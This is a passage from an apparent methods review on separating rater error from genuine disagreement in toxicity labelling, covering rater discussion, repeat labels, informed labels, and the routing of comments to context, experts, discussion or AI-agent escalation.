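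Discussion worked even better on word puzzles, where the accuracy of 12 workers rose from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues had designed each puzzle to have one best answer, which a partner could demonstrate by explaining the clues. Discussion may settle a dispute over a clear moderation rule in a similar way, but probably not one over how rude a joke has to be before it counts as toxic.

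### Discussion in moderation projects

Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, labelled 1,954 short audio clips in English and Spanish. Three of the researchers spent about 30 to 45 seconds on each clip, listening to it, judging whether it was toxic, noting any social groups mentioned and checking the transcript. All three agreed about toxicity on 66 per cent of the clips.

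Each researcher then reviewed the majority's labels alone and flagged any they disputed. They flagged 7 per cent of the clips and discussed those as a group. At the end, they still disagreed about the toxicity of eight clips and agreed that another 40 were impossible to judge.

Most disagreements never reached discussion, so the small number of unresolved clips may make it look more effective than it was. The researchers had been split on about 660 clips but flagged only about 140. In the other cases, nearly four fifths of the total, the outvoted researchers let the majority's label stand. Some had probably noticed their own mistake, but others may have decided that the clip wasn't worth an argument, and the final labels don't show which.

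The group sessions also gave people another chance to listen. Bell and colleagues report that many unclear clips became clearer when people replayed the original audio, so some of the benefit may have come from the recording rather than from the discussion. But the clips lasted between two and eight seconds, and the group could not recover context that the recording left out. They never found out, for example, whether "We are gonna have a talk, you and me. You fuckers" was a joke.

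The effect of discussion can be hard to isolate. In *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief* (Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues, 2025), a project on language about autistic people, six raters labelled sentences over several rounds and discussed the difficult ones after each. Agreement rose from −0.3, which is worse than chance, to a moderate level. Rizvi and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion and feedback from raters are likely to help. But every round used different sentences, and the researchers also kept changing the labels, eventually dropping the distinction between implicit and explicit abuse. Simpler labels could have raised agreement without any discussion.

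The raters also felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others, and tended to choose "unrelated" instead. For some sentences, half the raters had individually chosen a label meaning "ableist but not anti-autistic", but the group used only "explicitly anti-autistic", so that distinction was lost.

One sentence described young autistic children's "atypical response" to other people's fear. Raters first labelled it implicitly ableist, then explicitly ableist after a discussion changed how they understood the word "atypical". The new label may be a correction if they learned something about how autistic people hear the word, but it reflects a new standard if the discussion simply made them stricter. The raters also concluded that over half of the difficult sentences needed more context. Discussion can reveal that context is missing, but someone still has to find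 the rest of the conversation.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues describe a benchmark of posts from the social network Bluesky. Two members of the team labeled 1,000 random posts for it under the platform's definitions. They disagreed on 31 posts, settled 21 of them by discussion and left the other ten to a third person. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts ended up with the label "unsafe", so the disputes could have decided a large part of that category.

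The two raters also refined the guidelines as they talked, so some of the 21 agreements may have come from a clearer rule rather than a corrected mistake. They judged every post without its replies or any links, and if both misread a post in the same way, it would never have come up for discussion.

### Why people may agree without being right

Agreement rises whenever one rater adopts another's label, whatever the reason. For example, three raters might review a post containing the neo-Nazi code 88, which only one of them understands. If she explains it, the group can correct an error that a majority vote would have kept. But if she goes along with the other two because they seem certain, all three agree on the wrong label.

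People defer more easily to someone with authority. A student may defer to the researcher who wrote the guidelines, and a new moderator to a team leader. The raters in Myanmar may have deferred to their trainer. Fluent or persistent speakers can also sway a group. Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups were more likely to reach agreement when one member wrote much more than another. On the sentences with known answers, those agreements were also more likely to be correct, perhaps because the person with the decisive point did most of the explaining. When a moderation label has no known answer, raters can reach the same agreement because one of them explained the point well or because one of them was domineering.

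Tired raters may agree simply to end the conversation. Deadlines make this worse. Schaekermann and colleagues cite earlier research which found that time limits reduce the number of arguments people exchange and polarise the discussion. They also cite a study in which jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their minds more often and were more confident in the verdict. Raters' confidence in a label after a discussion therefore doesn't show that the label is right.

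Minority views are the most likely to be lost in discussion. A panel's only ingroup rater may be the only one who recognises an insult, but may also be tired of explaining it to outsiders. Even when everyone understands the comment, a rater who finds it offensive may drop the objection to avoid conflict. If the task is to record raters' own views, this loses data, so raters should give their labels before any discussion, and those first labels should remain the main result.

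### How to run a discussion

Several precautions make it easier for raters to change their minds for good reasons and to keep their opinion otherwise:

- Ask for a label and a written reason before anyone sees another rater's answer. Keep both, because they are the only record of what people thought independently.
- Check first whether the disputed comment is missing its thread or needs an expert, because discussion can supply neither.
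- Use text chat with made-up names where possible, and leave supervisors out of the group.
- Ask for the final label privately, and don't reveal anyone's vote until everybody has voted.
- Let raters remain divided, and record the split. A forced choice turns "we disagree" into a label that looks certain.
- Pay for the time a discussion takes, whether or not it ends in agreement.

Bonuses for group discussion are easy to get wrong. Schaekermann and colleagues offered workers a bonus if everyone in their group voted for the correct answer. "Irresolvable" could count as correct, but a lone dissenter could still cost the group its bonus. Most texts had no expert answer to check against, so the researchers ended up paying every group that agreed on one of the two labels.

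For important comments, two or three separate groups can discuss the same dispute. If they all reach the same label, it is unlikely that one forceful speaker decided it, though the groups may all have missed the same thing. If they reach different labels, the result depends on who was in each group.

Before paying for discussion throughout a project, a commissioner can test it on comments whose correct label under the guidelines is already clear, including some that the majority of raters first got wrong. Each rater first labels every comment alone. The same raters then label the comments again, a random half after discussion and the other half without it. The commissioner should count the labels that change from right to wrong as well as those that change from wrong to right.

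Suppose that, for every 100 first labels, discussion corrects 30 wrong labels and makes 5 correct ones wrong, while a second look without discussion corrects 12 and makes 4 wrong. The net gains are 25 and 8, so discussion itself adds 17 correct labels per 100. If discussion corrected 30 labels but made 22 wrong, it would do no better than the second look, even if every group ended in complete agreement.

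## Telling error from difference of opinion

If two raters still disagree after reading the thread and talking it over, they may have different opinions about what is toxic, one of them may have clicked the wrong button, or one may not know a fact that would change their mind. Whoever commissioned the labels can tell these cases apart by asking the raters the same question again, then giving them any missing information, and then asking for their reasons.

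### Asking the same rater twice

For *Consistency is Key*, 16 American crowd workers judged whether 50 tweets were offensive, then judged them again two weeks later. Previous raters had disagreed strongly about these tweets. A worker's second label differed from the first 25.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as two workers' labels differed from each other (31.7 per cent).

Few projects check whether raters give the same item the same label twice. A search of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics found only 56 that reported repeat labelling. Where the timing was clear, raters had usually seen the item again in the same session, when they may have remembered their answer. Two studies that compared intervals found that raters contradicted themselves more as the gap grew, so repeating items within a session probably makes raters look more consistent than they are.

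Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use repeat labels to estimate what raters stably think. They define a rater's primary label as the one the rater would give most often if they could judge the same comment many times without remembering. A slip is any label that differs from it, whether the cause is a wrong click, a misreading or a momentary change of heart. If a rater slips with probability *p*, two labels from that rater differ when exactly one of them is a slip:

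self-contradiction rate *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

A rater who contradicts themselves on 10 per cent of comments therefore slips on about 5 per cent.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to Civil Comments, which contains 100,696 repeat labels. They expected raters to be less consistent on contested comments, so they divided the comments into 20 groups by the share of raters who had called them toxic. When that share was between 55 and 60 per cent, raters contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time, which implies a slip rate of 17.6 per cent. Slips make a vote look more even than the raters' stable views are, so correcting for them changes a 60 to 40 vote on such a comment to about 65 to 35.

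A test of the method used 2,662 cases in which a rater had judged the same comment at least three times, and took the rater's most frequent answer as the primary label. Raters gave a different answer from their primary label 10.1 per cent of the time, and the method estimated 11.2 per cent.

Gordon and colleagues report an average slip rate of 12.2 per cent for the whole dataset, which looks too high for ordinary comments. In Yue's comparison, single Civil Comments raters disagreed with the majority on only about 9 per cent of comments, and that includes differences of opinion as well as slips. Perhaps the comments with repeat labels were harder than most. A commissioner should measure the slip rate on a random sample of the project's own comments instead of using a published one.

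A rater can give inconsistent answers without making a mistake. Gordon and colleagues point out that a fact checker who gives two answers about the same article may have concentrated on a different part each time, and might accept either answer. Some raters are unsure which rating to give, and asking for a range instead of a single rating can separate this uncertainty from disagreement.

### Slips, missing information and opinion

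Suppose raters contradict their own earlier yes-or-no labels 10 per cent of the time, and two raters differ 25 per cent of the time. Let *s* be the share of comments on which the two raters' primary labels differ. If their primary labels are the same, they disagree only when one of them slips, which happens 10 per cent of the time. If their primary labels differ, they disagree unless exactly one of them slips, so they disagree 90 per cent of the time. Together:

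observed disagreement = *r*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*)*s* = *r* + (1 − 2*r*)*s*

0.25 = 0.10 + 0.80*s*

This gives *s* = 0.19, so the raters have a stable difference on about 19 per cent of comments.

The raters then get the conversation and a briefing on the subject, and their disagreement falls from 25 to 18 per cent. If they still contradict themselves 10 per cent of the time, *s* is now 0.10. For 1,000 comments, the numbers are:

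| | Comment alone | With context and briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree | 250 | 180 |
| – because of a slip | 81 | 90 |
| – because of a stable difference | 169 | 90 |
| Stable difference hidden by a slip | 19 | 10 |
| All stable differences | 188 | 100 |

Missing information accounts for the fall from 188 disagreements to 100. The remaining 100 may be real differences of opinion, though the raters may still lack information the briefing left out. The fall is a net figure, because any new disagreements that context creates offset some of those it resolves.

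The calculation assumes that there are only two labels, that all raters slip equally often in both directions, and that one rater's slips are independent of another's. The last assumption fails when two raters misread the same confusing sentence. The briefing may also make raters more consistent. If self-contradictions fall from 10 to 6 per cent after it, the remaining stable difference is 14 per cent instead of 10. Raters therefore need to repeat some labels in both conditions.

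Averaging over easy and hard comments can also mislead. Suppose raters never slip or disagree on half the comments, but on the other half they contradict themselves 20 per cent of the time and each other 50 per cent. The overall rates are still 10 and 25 per cent. The true value of *s* is 50 per cent on the hard half, and therefore 25 per cent overall, but the simple calculation gives 19 per cent. Grouping comments by how evenly the votes split, as Gordon and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

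The sample has to be fairly large. With 500 pairs of labels in each condition, the fall from 19 to 10 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

For the 50 tweets in *Consistency is Key*, the same formula gives a stable difference on 12.5 per cent of comparisons. Stable differences would then explain only about three in ten of the disagreements between workers, and slips would explain the rest. The true share of stable differences is probably higher, because some tweets were harder than others. The figure is also imprecise, because there were only 16 workers. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat every disagreement about these tweets as a difference of opinion.

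Repeat labels can also help show whether a dispute over an individual comment comes from error or a difference of opinion. In the example, if two raters disagree and both give the same answers again later, there is about a 97 per cent chance that they have a stable difference of opinion. A project that only wants to sort its disputes can therefore ask raters to relabel only the disputed comments. It can't estimate the general slip rate that way, because slips are more common in disputed comments than in others.

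### Stable ignorance and shared ignorance

A stable label can still be an error. Chew and colleagues divide the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies, and momentary noise such as distraction. In their example, raters judge whether claims are true, including the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. Asked twice, a rater with medical knowledge says "true" both times, and another rater says "false" both times. Their repeated labels would look like a consistent difference of opinion, although the second rater just doesn't know the answer.

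In the version for subjective tasks, each rater's personal true label consists of an interpretation that everyone shares plus the individual's own departure from it. Chew and colleagues' invented examples show two raters judging four remarks twice:

| Source of variation | Remark | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal interpretation | "You're being ridiculous." | Offensive, offensive | Not, not |
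| Difficulty of the item | "Oh, that's just perfect." | Offensive, not | Not, offensive |
| Stable tendency | "Whatever you say, boss." | Offensive, offensive | Not, not |
| Momentary noise | "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | Not, not | Offensive, not |

Each rater gives the same label to "You're being ridiculous" and "Whatever you say, boss". The raters have different opinions about the first remark, but both would object to the second if rater 2 noticed the sarcasm. The labels don't show this difference, even if the raters repeat them many times. In the model, rater 2 later rejects their own label for the second remark. In practice, someone who regularly misses sarcasm will probably miss it again on review unless another person points it out.

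A rater who keeps making the same error for lack of information therefore looks like one with a stable opinion until someone supplies that information. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that consistent disagreement between groups of raters might come from unequal expertise, with specialists in one group and novices in the other.

Chew and colleagues tried the model on VariErr, a set of sentence pairs whose labels were later reviewed by four raters. How often raters rejected their own labels varied greatly from rater to rater but hardly at all with the sentences. Chew and colleagues see this as evidence that the task is better described by a separate truth for each rater than by a single shared one. But four people are a small basis for that conclusion, and some of them may just have been more willing to admit mistakes.

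Disagreement and inconsistency also don't show whether all raters lack the same fact. Ten raters who see "A brick is more effective" without the violent comment it answers may all call it acceptable, and do so again two weeks later. The disagreement and self-contradiction rates for that comment are then both zero, but the label is still wrong. *Consistency is Key* proposes that high agreement and high consistency together indicate a straightforward item and good-quality data, which would be wrong here. Chew and colleagues' analysis would also miss this error, because it defines an error as a departure from the consensus.

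To find errors that all the raters made, a project has to send a random sample of the comments they agreed on to subject experts and to raters who can see the thread. Most of these comments will be ones that every rater accepted. Some labels will change by chance when a different panel judges them, so the count of changed labels needs to be corrected for this. If none of 300 such labels changes, the rate of errors that expertise and the thread would reveal is probably below 1 per cent. This rate excludes errors that only other information would reveal.

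### Asking raters to judge each other's reasons

Asking raters to explain their labels can reveal mistakes that don't show in the labels alone. For VariErr, Weber-Genzel and colleagues had raters review their own explanations and one another's. They counted a label as an error only if none of the raters who had chosen it stood by their own explanation. By that rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels, or about 15 per cent, were errors.

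In one pair of sentences about newspaper preprints, the first gave a price that might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second gave a price of as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." Others pointed out that the first sentence gave no maximum price. On review, the first rater rejected their own explanation, but two of the other three raters accepted it. Whether the label counts as an error or a defensible answer therefore depends on whether its author or a majority of the other raters decides.

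Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that raters had themselves withdrawn, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels whose explanations most of the other raters accepted. The 0.69 is partly a result of the method, because removing labels that other raters reject is bound to raise agreement. A rater's own withdrawal is better evidence of error, since it doesn't depend on how many people share the rater's view.

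Each of the original raters took about 26 hours to label and explain 500 items and 15 hours to judge the explanations, or roughly five minutes per item in total. A moderation project could spend that much time on a few hundred disputed comments but hardly on a whole training set.

Unlike moderators, the raters didn't need a thread or local knowledge, because the sentence pairs were complete in themselves. With real comments, raters can learn from another rater's explanation what a code such as 88 means. If nobody on the panel knows the code, no explanation will mention it, and all the raters will keep their mistaken labels. Raters may also defer to a confident explanation, as they can in a discussion. To measure that risk, a project can have half the raters review their labels without seeing other people's explanations, then have an expert check the changes in both groups.

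### What highlighted words can show

A cheaper way to learn raters' reasons is to have them highlight the words that led to their label. HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, includes such highlights. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked at posts where the workers split only between hate speech and offensive. If disagreement came from careless reading, workers with different labels should have highlighted different words.

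The words that two workers highlighted overlapped about as much when their labels differed as when they matched. The researchers measured overlap as the number of words that both workers had highlighted, divided by the number that at least one had highlighted. It averaged 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, a difference that chance could easily produce. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. The researchers conclude that the workers probably drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places.

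The workers' agreement on which words to highlight is reasonable evidence that they had read the posts, but much weaker evidence that they had understood them in the same way. Two people can highlight the same slur even if only one knows that members of the group it targets use it among themselves. If a short post contains one obvious slur, nearly everyone will highlight it, whatever they know about the author or the conversation.

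The analysis also leaves out posts that any of the three workers called normal. Many of the remaining disagreements would be irrelevant to a platform that removes both hate speech and offensive posts, and the analysis omits the important ones, which are about whether to remove a post at all. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to distinguish different thresholds from noise, since raters may split two to one because one of them misread the post.

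Highlighting would be more useful if raters also said what the highlighted word means in context. If one rater answers "an insult to gay men" and the other "a cigarette", they have understood the word differently. If they give the same meaning but different labels, a difference in standards becomes more likely.

### Sorting disagreements by cause

Raters or researchers can also go through disagreements one by one and decide what caused them. Schouten and colleagues had raters do this when they reviewed their descriptions of what 47 ToxiREX comments implied. The raters separated errors from disagreements that followed from an earlier answer, answers that were all correct at once, readings that differed but were all valid, and conflicts that fitted no other category.

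All the raters gave matching answers about a comment's overall meaning in only 4 per cent of cases. Correcting errors and allowing for compatible answers raised this to 43 per cent. In another 36 per cent, raters disagreed but accepted that the other readings were valid. In the remaining 21 per cent, raters had at least one conflict that they could not explain in any of these ways.

Raters can give different answers that are compatible. These cases are easy to overlook because they are neither errors nor differences of opinion. One comment discussed the earthquake in Turkey, President Erdogan's turn away from secularism, and whether God was punishing the country. One rater described harm to Muslim Turks, while the others described bad behaviour by Erdogan or his government. The comment covers both, and the raters concentrated on different parts. The same thing can happen with a yes-or-no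 label if one rater judges a comment's opening joke and another judges the insult at the end. Asking raters which rule a comment breaks, and where, would reveal this.

The raters, who already agreed on whether each comment was toxic, were judging their own work and may have been generous in calling each other's readings valid.

The trained linguist who sorted disputed tweets for Sandri and colleagues attributed two thirds of the disagreements to subjectivity. *Consistency is Key* collected repeat labels for tweets from the same collection, and stable differences accounted for only about three in ten disagreements. These results are hard to reconcile, although the two studies used different raters and selected different tweets, and a rater who is torn about a subjective question may answer it differently each time. But the linguist could see only the labels and the text, so could not know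 whether a rater would have given the same answer again.

The categories may also overstate how common subjectivity is. The raters were anonymous, so Sandri and colleagues inferred personal bias mainly from the topic, reasoning that people are likely to disagree about divisive subjects such as politics. They could easily have mistaken a rater's misunderstanding of a political tweet for personal bias.

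Some disagreements caused by missing knowledge were probably classed as ambiguity. One tweet reads "George Floyd cured Covid-19 and opened up the economy!" Sandri and colleagues explain that raters need knowledge of the world to recognise the irony, yet they class the tweet as ambiguous. If a briefing would help with tweets like this, the count of 360 disagreements attributed to missing information is too low. A commissioner can use these categories to decide which remedies to test, but should not treat the totals as measurements of opinion and error.

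*Consistency is Key* shows how difficult it is to sort disputed items. Two researchers read them and labelled each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. On the offensiveness task, their agreement was only 0.26. Their categories also had no significant relationship with how often raters had agreed with each other or with themselves. This is weak evidence against the theory that high consistency with low agreement indicates subjectivity, because the researchers agreed so little about which items were subjective.

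### When facts and values are mixed

Some labels depend on a factual belief and a moral standard at the same time. Under Schouten and colleagues' scheme, a claim that a group has some positive quality can count as toxic only if an expert would disbelieve it. One of their examples is "white people invented civilization". Imagine three raters who read this comment:

| Rater | Believes the claim is | Label if it were true | Label if it were false | Label given |
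|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | Acceptable | Toxic | Acceptable |
| B | False | Acceptable | Toxic | Toxic |
| C | False | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |

Raters A and B apply the same standard but disagree about whether the claim is true. Rater C objects to ranking people by race even if it is true. All three would probably repeat their labels two weeks later and highlight the same words, so neither repeat labeling nor highlighting can distinguish A's factual mistake from C's objection on principle. Asking raters to write down their reasons would work better, as long as A writes something like "that's just history" and not "this is fine".

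The next step is to tell rater A the relevant fact, such as that early civilisations arose in Mesopotamia, Egypt, India, China and the Americas. If A then switches to "toxic", all three raters agree, but A and C still have different standards and would disagree about whether a true claim was toxic. Supplying a fact can therefore remove an error but also hide a difference of opinion.

The two conditional questions in the table show this difference. Raters who give the same pair of answers can disagree only about the fact, while raters whose pairs differ have different standards, even if their final labels match. The questions are worth asking when a project will reuse its guidelines, because raters with different standards may agree on one comment and disagree on the next.

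Rater A may also refuse to believe the fact. If the task is to apply a platform's rule, the guidelines can name the sources that settle factual questions, and A has to follow them. If the task is to record people's own views, the commissioner should keep A's label and record A's belief with it, because the disagreement isn't purely about values and A has already had the information that was supposed to correct the label.

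For other comments, there is no clear fact to give raters. Sandri and colleagues cite a tweet that calls Black Lives Matter a terrorist organisation. A briefing could state whether any government lists it as one. But people also use "terrorist" to condemn a group they consider dangerous, and an official list can't settle whether the word is true in that sense. Raters can't say how they would label the tweet "if it were true" until they agree on what would make it true. If asking raters for their reasons doesn't explain the disagreement, the accurate result is a split label with the cause marked as unknown.

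### The perspectivist objection

Perspectivism is the view that datasets should preserve raters' different judgements instead of reducing them to one correct answer. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* covers many datasets that keep each person's labels, often on highly subjective topics. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) calls it a "gross oversimplification" to minimise disagreement and "fix" datasets.

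The objection to separating error from opinion is that the majority usually decides what counts as an error. Suppose nine raters read a comment as a harmless joke and the tenth recognises it as an insult that people have used against her. If the project calls her label a mistake, it discards the label that should have corrected the other nine. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, warn that majority votes can silence underrepresented groups. They also note that disagreement can come from careless work, ambiguity or missing information, so preserving every label can preserve errors too.

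Some of the methods described above favour the majority. If one rater in ten objects to a comment, and the estimated slip rate for comments of that kind is over 10 per cent, Gordon and colleagues' correction reduces the objection to zero, even if that rater would object every time. For datasets without repeat labels, they estimate the slip rate from how well a program can predict each rater's answers from other people's, and they acknowledge that this works badly for stable views that don't belong to any group. VariErr's peer review has a similar effect because it judges labels by what the other raters accept.

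A lone dissent is weak evidence of carelessness. Sandri and colleagues found only ten cases of sloppy work among 1,056 tweets on which one rater disagreed with four others. Subjectivity, ambiguity and missing information occurred in almost the same proportions in these tweets as in those on which raters split three to two.

An informed label is the label a rater would give if better informed. Comparing raters' labels with their own informed labels avoids confusing error with difference of opinion. A person who learns the relevant facts, thinks again and still objects has not made an error, even if everyone else disagrees. If nine out of ten raters change their labels once the tenth explains what they missed, the majority was wrong.

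Well-informed people can still disagree. In *PerspectiveMod* (Vecchi, Falk and colleagues, 2025), five experts with experience of online moderation judged whether comments from discussion forums needed a moderator to step in. They could see the topic and the preceding comment where these were available, but their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.055). The reasons for stepping in included keeping a discussion on topic and improving its quality as well as stopping abuse, so the experts probably had different goals in mind. More background information would not have settled which goal to put first, although clearer instructions might have.

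The objection is still partly right, because someone has to choose which facts are relevant. A briefing about a reclaimed slur might explain that members of the targeted group use it affectionately but omit that many of them hate it. Raters would then move towards one side of a real dispute, and the project would record the change as a correction. Raters on both sides should therefore be able to propose facts, and every rater should see all the facts that an independent expert confirms. The commissioner can then count how many labels change in each direction. If nearly all the changes are minority raters adopting the majority's label, someone from the minority should check the briefing before the project treats those changes as corrected errors.

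## Deciding which comments get context, experts or discussion

Showing raters the full conversation around every comment would take time and make some labels worse, because context occasionally misleads raters. Experts are scarce, and discussing every comment would be expensive. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) paid 25 crowd workers $7 each to rate ten comments apiece, a total of $175 for five ratings of each of 50 comments. They paid another 20 workers $20 each, a total of $400, to discuss comments.

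Help is also wasted if it addresses the wrong problem, such as when raters discuss a comment but none of them has seen the thread they need to judge it. A project therefore needs a way to use a cheap first round of labels to tell whether each comment needs context, an expert or discussion.

### Measuring doubt and disagreement separately

In Judgment Sieve, each rater marks the range of toxicity scores they would accept for a comment, instead of a single score. They compare the comment with examples along a scale to find the lowest acceptable point, then the highest. A wide range means the rater is unsure, while narrow ranges in different places mean the raters are sure but disagree.

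Chen and Zhang turn the ranges into two numbers. If there are N raters, and the range of rater i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

ambiguity = (1/N) × Σᵢ (uᵢ − lᵢ)

disagreement = −(1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [overlap(i, j) − (uⱼ − lⱼ)]

Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. Overlap(i, j) is the share of rater i's range that rater j's range also covers. The formula subtracts the width of rater j's range because wide ranges overlap by chance. A range that covers 60 per cent of the scale should, on average, cover about 60 per cent of any other range. Disagreement is positive if the ranges overlap less than expected by chance and negative if they overlap more.

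| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Ambiguity | Disagreement | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Discussion |
| 0.2–0.8 | 0.3–0.9 | 0.6 | −0.23 | More context |

The narrow ranges don't overlap, so each rater's agreement with the other is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and reversing the sign gives a disagreement of 0.2. These raters are fairly sure of different answers and should discuss them. The wide ranges overlap from 0.3 to 0.8, which is 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 of each range. Subtracting the expected 0.6 leaves 0.23, so disagreement is −0.23. Both of these raters are unsure about the comment and should see more of the conversation.

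The disagreement score adds up the overlaps with every other rater, so it depends on the size of the panel, and a project with panels of different sizes should divide it by N − 1. The score also corrects too little for chance overlap when ranges are wide, because both ranges have to fit on the scale. Two ranges 0.6 wide always overlap. If raters placed them at random, disagreement would average about −0.18, compared with −0.03 for ranges 0.2 wide. So when context makes raters surer and their ranges narrower, disagreement can appear to rise even if the raters are no further apart.

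Comments above a cutoff for ambiguity get context, and comments above a cutoff for disagreement go to a discussion group. In their simulation, Chen and Zhang prioritized context for comments above both cutoffs, because discussion may fail when information is missing. Each discussion group also writes a guideline that would settle similar disputes. The project adds it to everyone's instructions and can then repeat the cycle.

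For yes-or-no labels, raters could divide their certainty between the two answers. A rater who answers 50–50 is unsure, while two raters disagree if one answers 95–5 and the other 5–95.

### Results on 50 Wikipedia comments

Chen and Zhang tested the method on 50 short Wikipedia comments from the data that Pavlopoulos and colleagues had collected. Three separate groups of 25 workers rated the comments. One group saw only the comment, one saw it with its parent comment, and one saw it with five new guidelines that other workers had written in discussions. Each comment received five ratings from each group.

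| Help | Effect on the tenth of comments with the worst scores | Effect on all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Parent comment | Ambiguity fell by 25.7% | Ambiguity fell; disagreement rose by 3.54% |
| Guidelines from discussion | Disagreement fell by 11.2% | No significant change |

The 3.54 per cent rise had a p-value of 0.026, above the strict threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance. Narrower ranges could also explain some of the rise.

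A tenth of 50 comments is only five. Extreme scores also tend to fall when measured again, because a comment can rank among the most ambiguous partly because some of its raters were unusually hesitant. The comparison with the other kind of help partly answers this objection, since workers rated the most ambiguous comments again in both conditions, but ambiguity fell significantly only when they saw the parent. However, Chen and Zhang report a significant difference only from the original ratings, not between the two kinds of help. A group that rated the same comments again without any help would have been a better control.

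One of the new guidelines was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Raters who follow it agree more because it changes the question they are answering, so the fall in disagreement doesn't mean that their earlier labels were wrong. Chen and Zhang found some of the guidelines too narrow or vague to help with other comments.

They then simulated targeted help by using the new ratings only for the worst tenth of comments on each measure and keeping the original ratings for the rest. Average ambiguity fell by 6.4 per cent and disagreement also fell slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Replacing only the most extreme scores with new measurements would lower the averages somewhat even if the help did nothing. The experiment is a reason to find out what a comment lacks before providing help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

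### Predicting which comments need their parent

A program can also look for comments that need context before any rater has seen them. Xenos and colleagues trained one on their 10,000 news-site comments, which had been labelled both with and without context. It uses only a comment's text to predict how much the share of raters who object will change when they see the parent comment. Given one context-sensitive comment and one that isn't, it ranks the context-sensitive one higher about 80 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance).

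To test it, the researchers picked the 250 comments with the highest predictions from a collection of about two million, and 250 more at random. Raters then labelled both sets with the parent in view, and 99 of the selected comments counted as context-sensitive, compared with 43 of the random ones. A project that can afford to show the parent for only some comments would therefore do much better choosing them with this program than at random.

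Not all of the 99 would have had a different final label. A comment counts as context-sensitive if, for example, two of ten raters object without the parent and none of five object with it. If each rater has a 20 per cent chance of objecting, five new raters would all accept the comment about a third of the time even if the parent made no difference, so the program may partly have learned to find comments that raters disagree about. But raters said more often for the selected comments that the parent helped, which suggests that the program found some real need for context.

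Xenos and colleagues subtract the share of objections with context from the share without it, so a high prediction means that the comment is likely to look *less* toxic in context. Some of the selected comments looked more toxic in context, but the program was not designed to put those first. "A brick is more effective", which is harmless alone and violent as a reply, should get a negative score. To catch hidden abuse, a project should also check the comments with the most negative predictions.

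### Escalating cases by disagreement among AI agents

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) use AI agents to choose comments for human review. They made five agents from one language model, using separate prompts to focus on harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each agent decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote its reasons. A program then measured how similar the five sets of reasons were. The agents counted as agreeing if at least four reached the same verdict.

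The researchers compared the results with human disagreement on 1,000 comments from a hate speech dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Agents' reasons | Agents' verdicts | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about the 127 comments on which the agents gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. Wawer and Chudziak treat this pattern as a possible sign of conflicting values and a good reason to involve a human. Their method had an AUC of 0.72 for identifying the quarter of comments that people disagreed about most, compared with 0.66 for counting the agents' votes.

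The method is less useful for deciding what kind of help a comment needs. In one of the 127 comments, the writer complained that "these people" were "destroying everything we built". The agents may have disagreed because they weighed free speech against harm differently, but the comment also didn't identify "these people". Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that missing context could explain the disagreement, so someone should look for the thread before asking a group to debate values.

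The agents split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 comments, perhaps because their prompts told them to favour different things. Sending all 762 to people would save little work, but sending only the 127 would catch at most about half of the comments in the most disputed quarter. The researchers consider comments suitable for an automatic decision if the agents agree for similar reasons, but people disagreed substantially about the 41 comments in that group. The researchers did not test whether any of this helps professional moderators make better decisions.

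### Doubt, disagreement and the cost of a mistake

Another common way to choose comments for review is by the model's uncertainty. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports a benchmark in which sending moderators the comments with uncertain predictions worked better than sending them those with high toxicity scores. Villate-Castillo and colleagues combine the model's uncertainty with a prediction of how much raters will disagree, and let moderators adjust the cutoff.

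The comments a model is unsure about can differ from those that human raters disagree on. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments. The model's uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying the comments that divided raters (an AUC of 0.46), but it was useful for choosing which comments to review to avoid serious mistakes.

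Yadav recommends reviewing comments for which the expected cost of a wrong decision is high. If *p* is the probability that a comment is toxic, that cost is the smaller of:

*p* × cost of leaving up a toxic comment

(1 − *p*) × cost of removing an acceptable one

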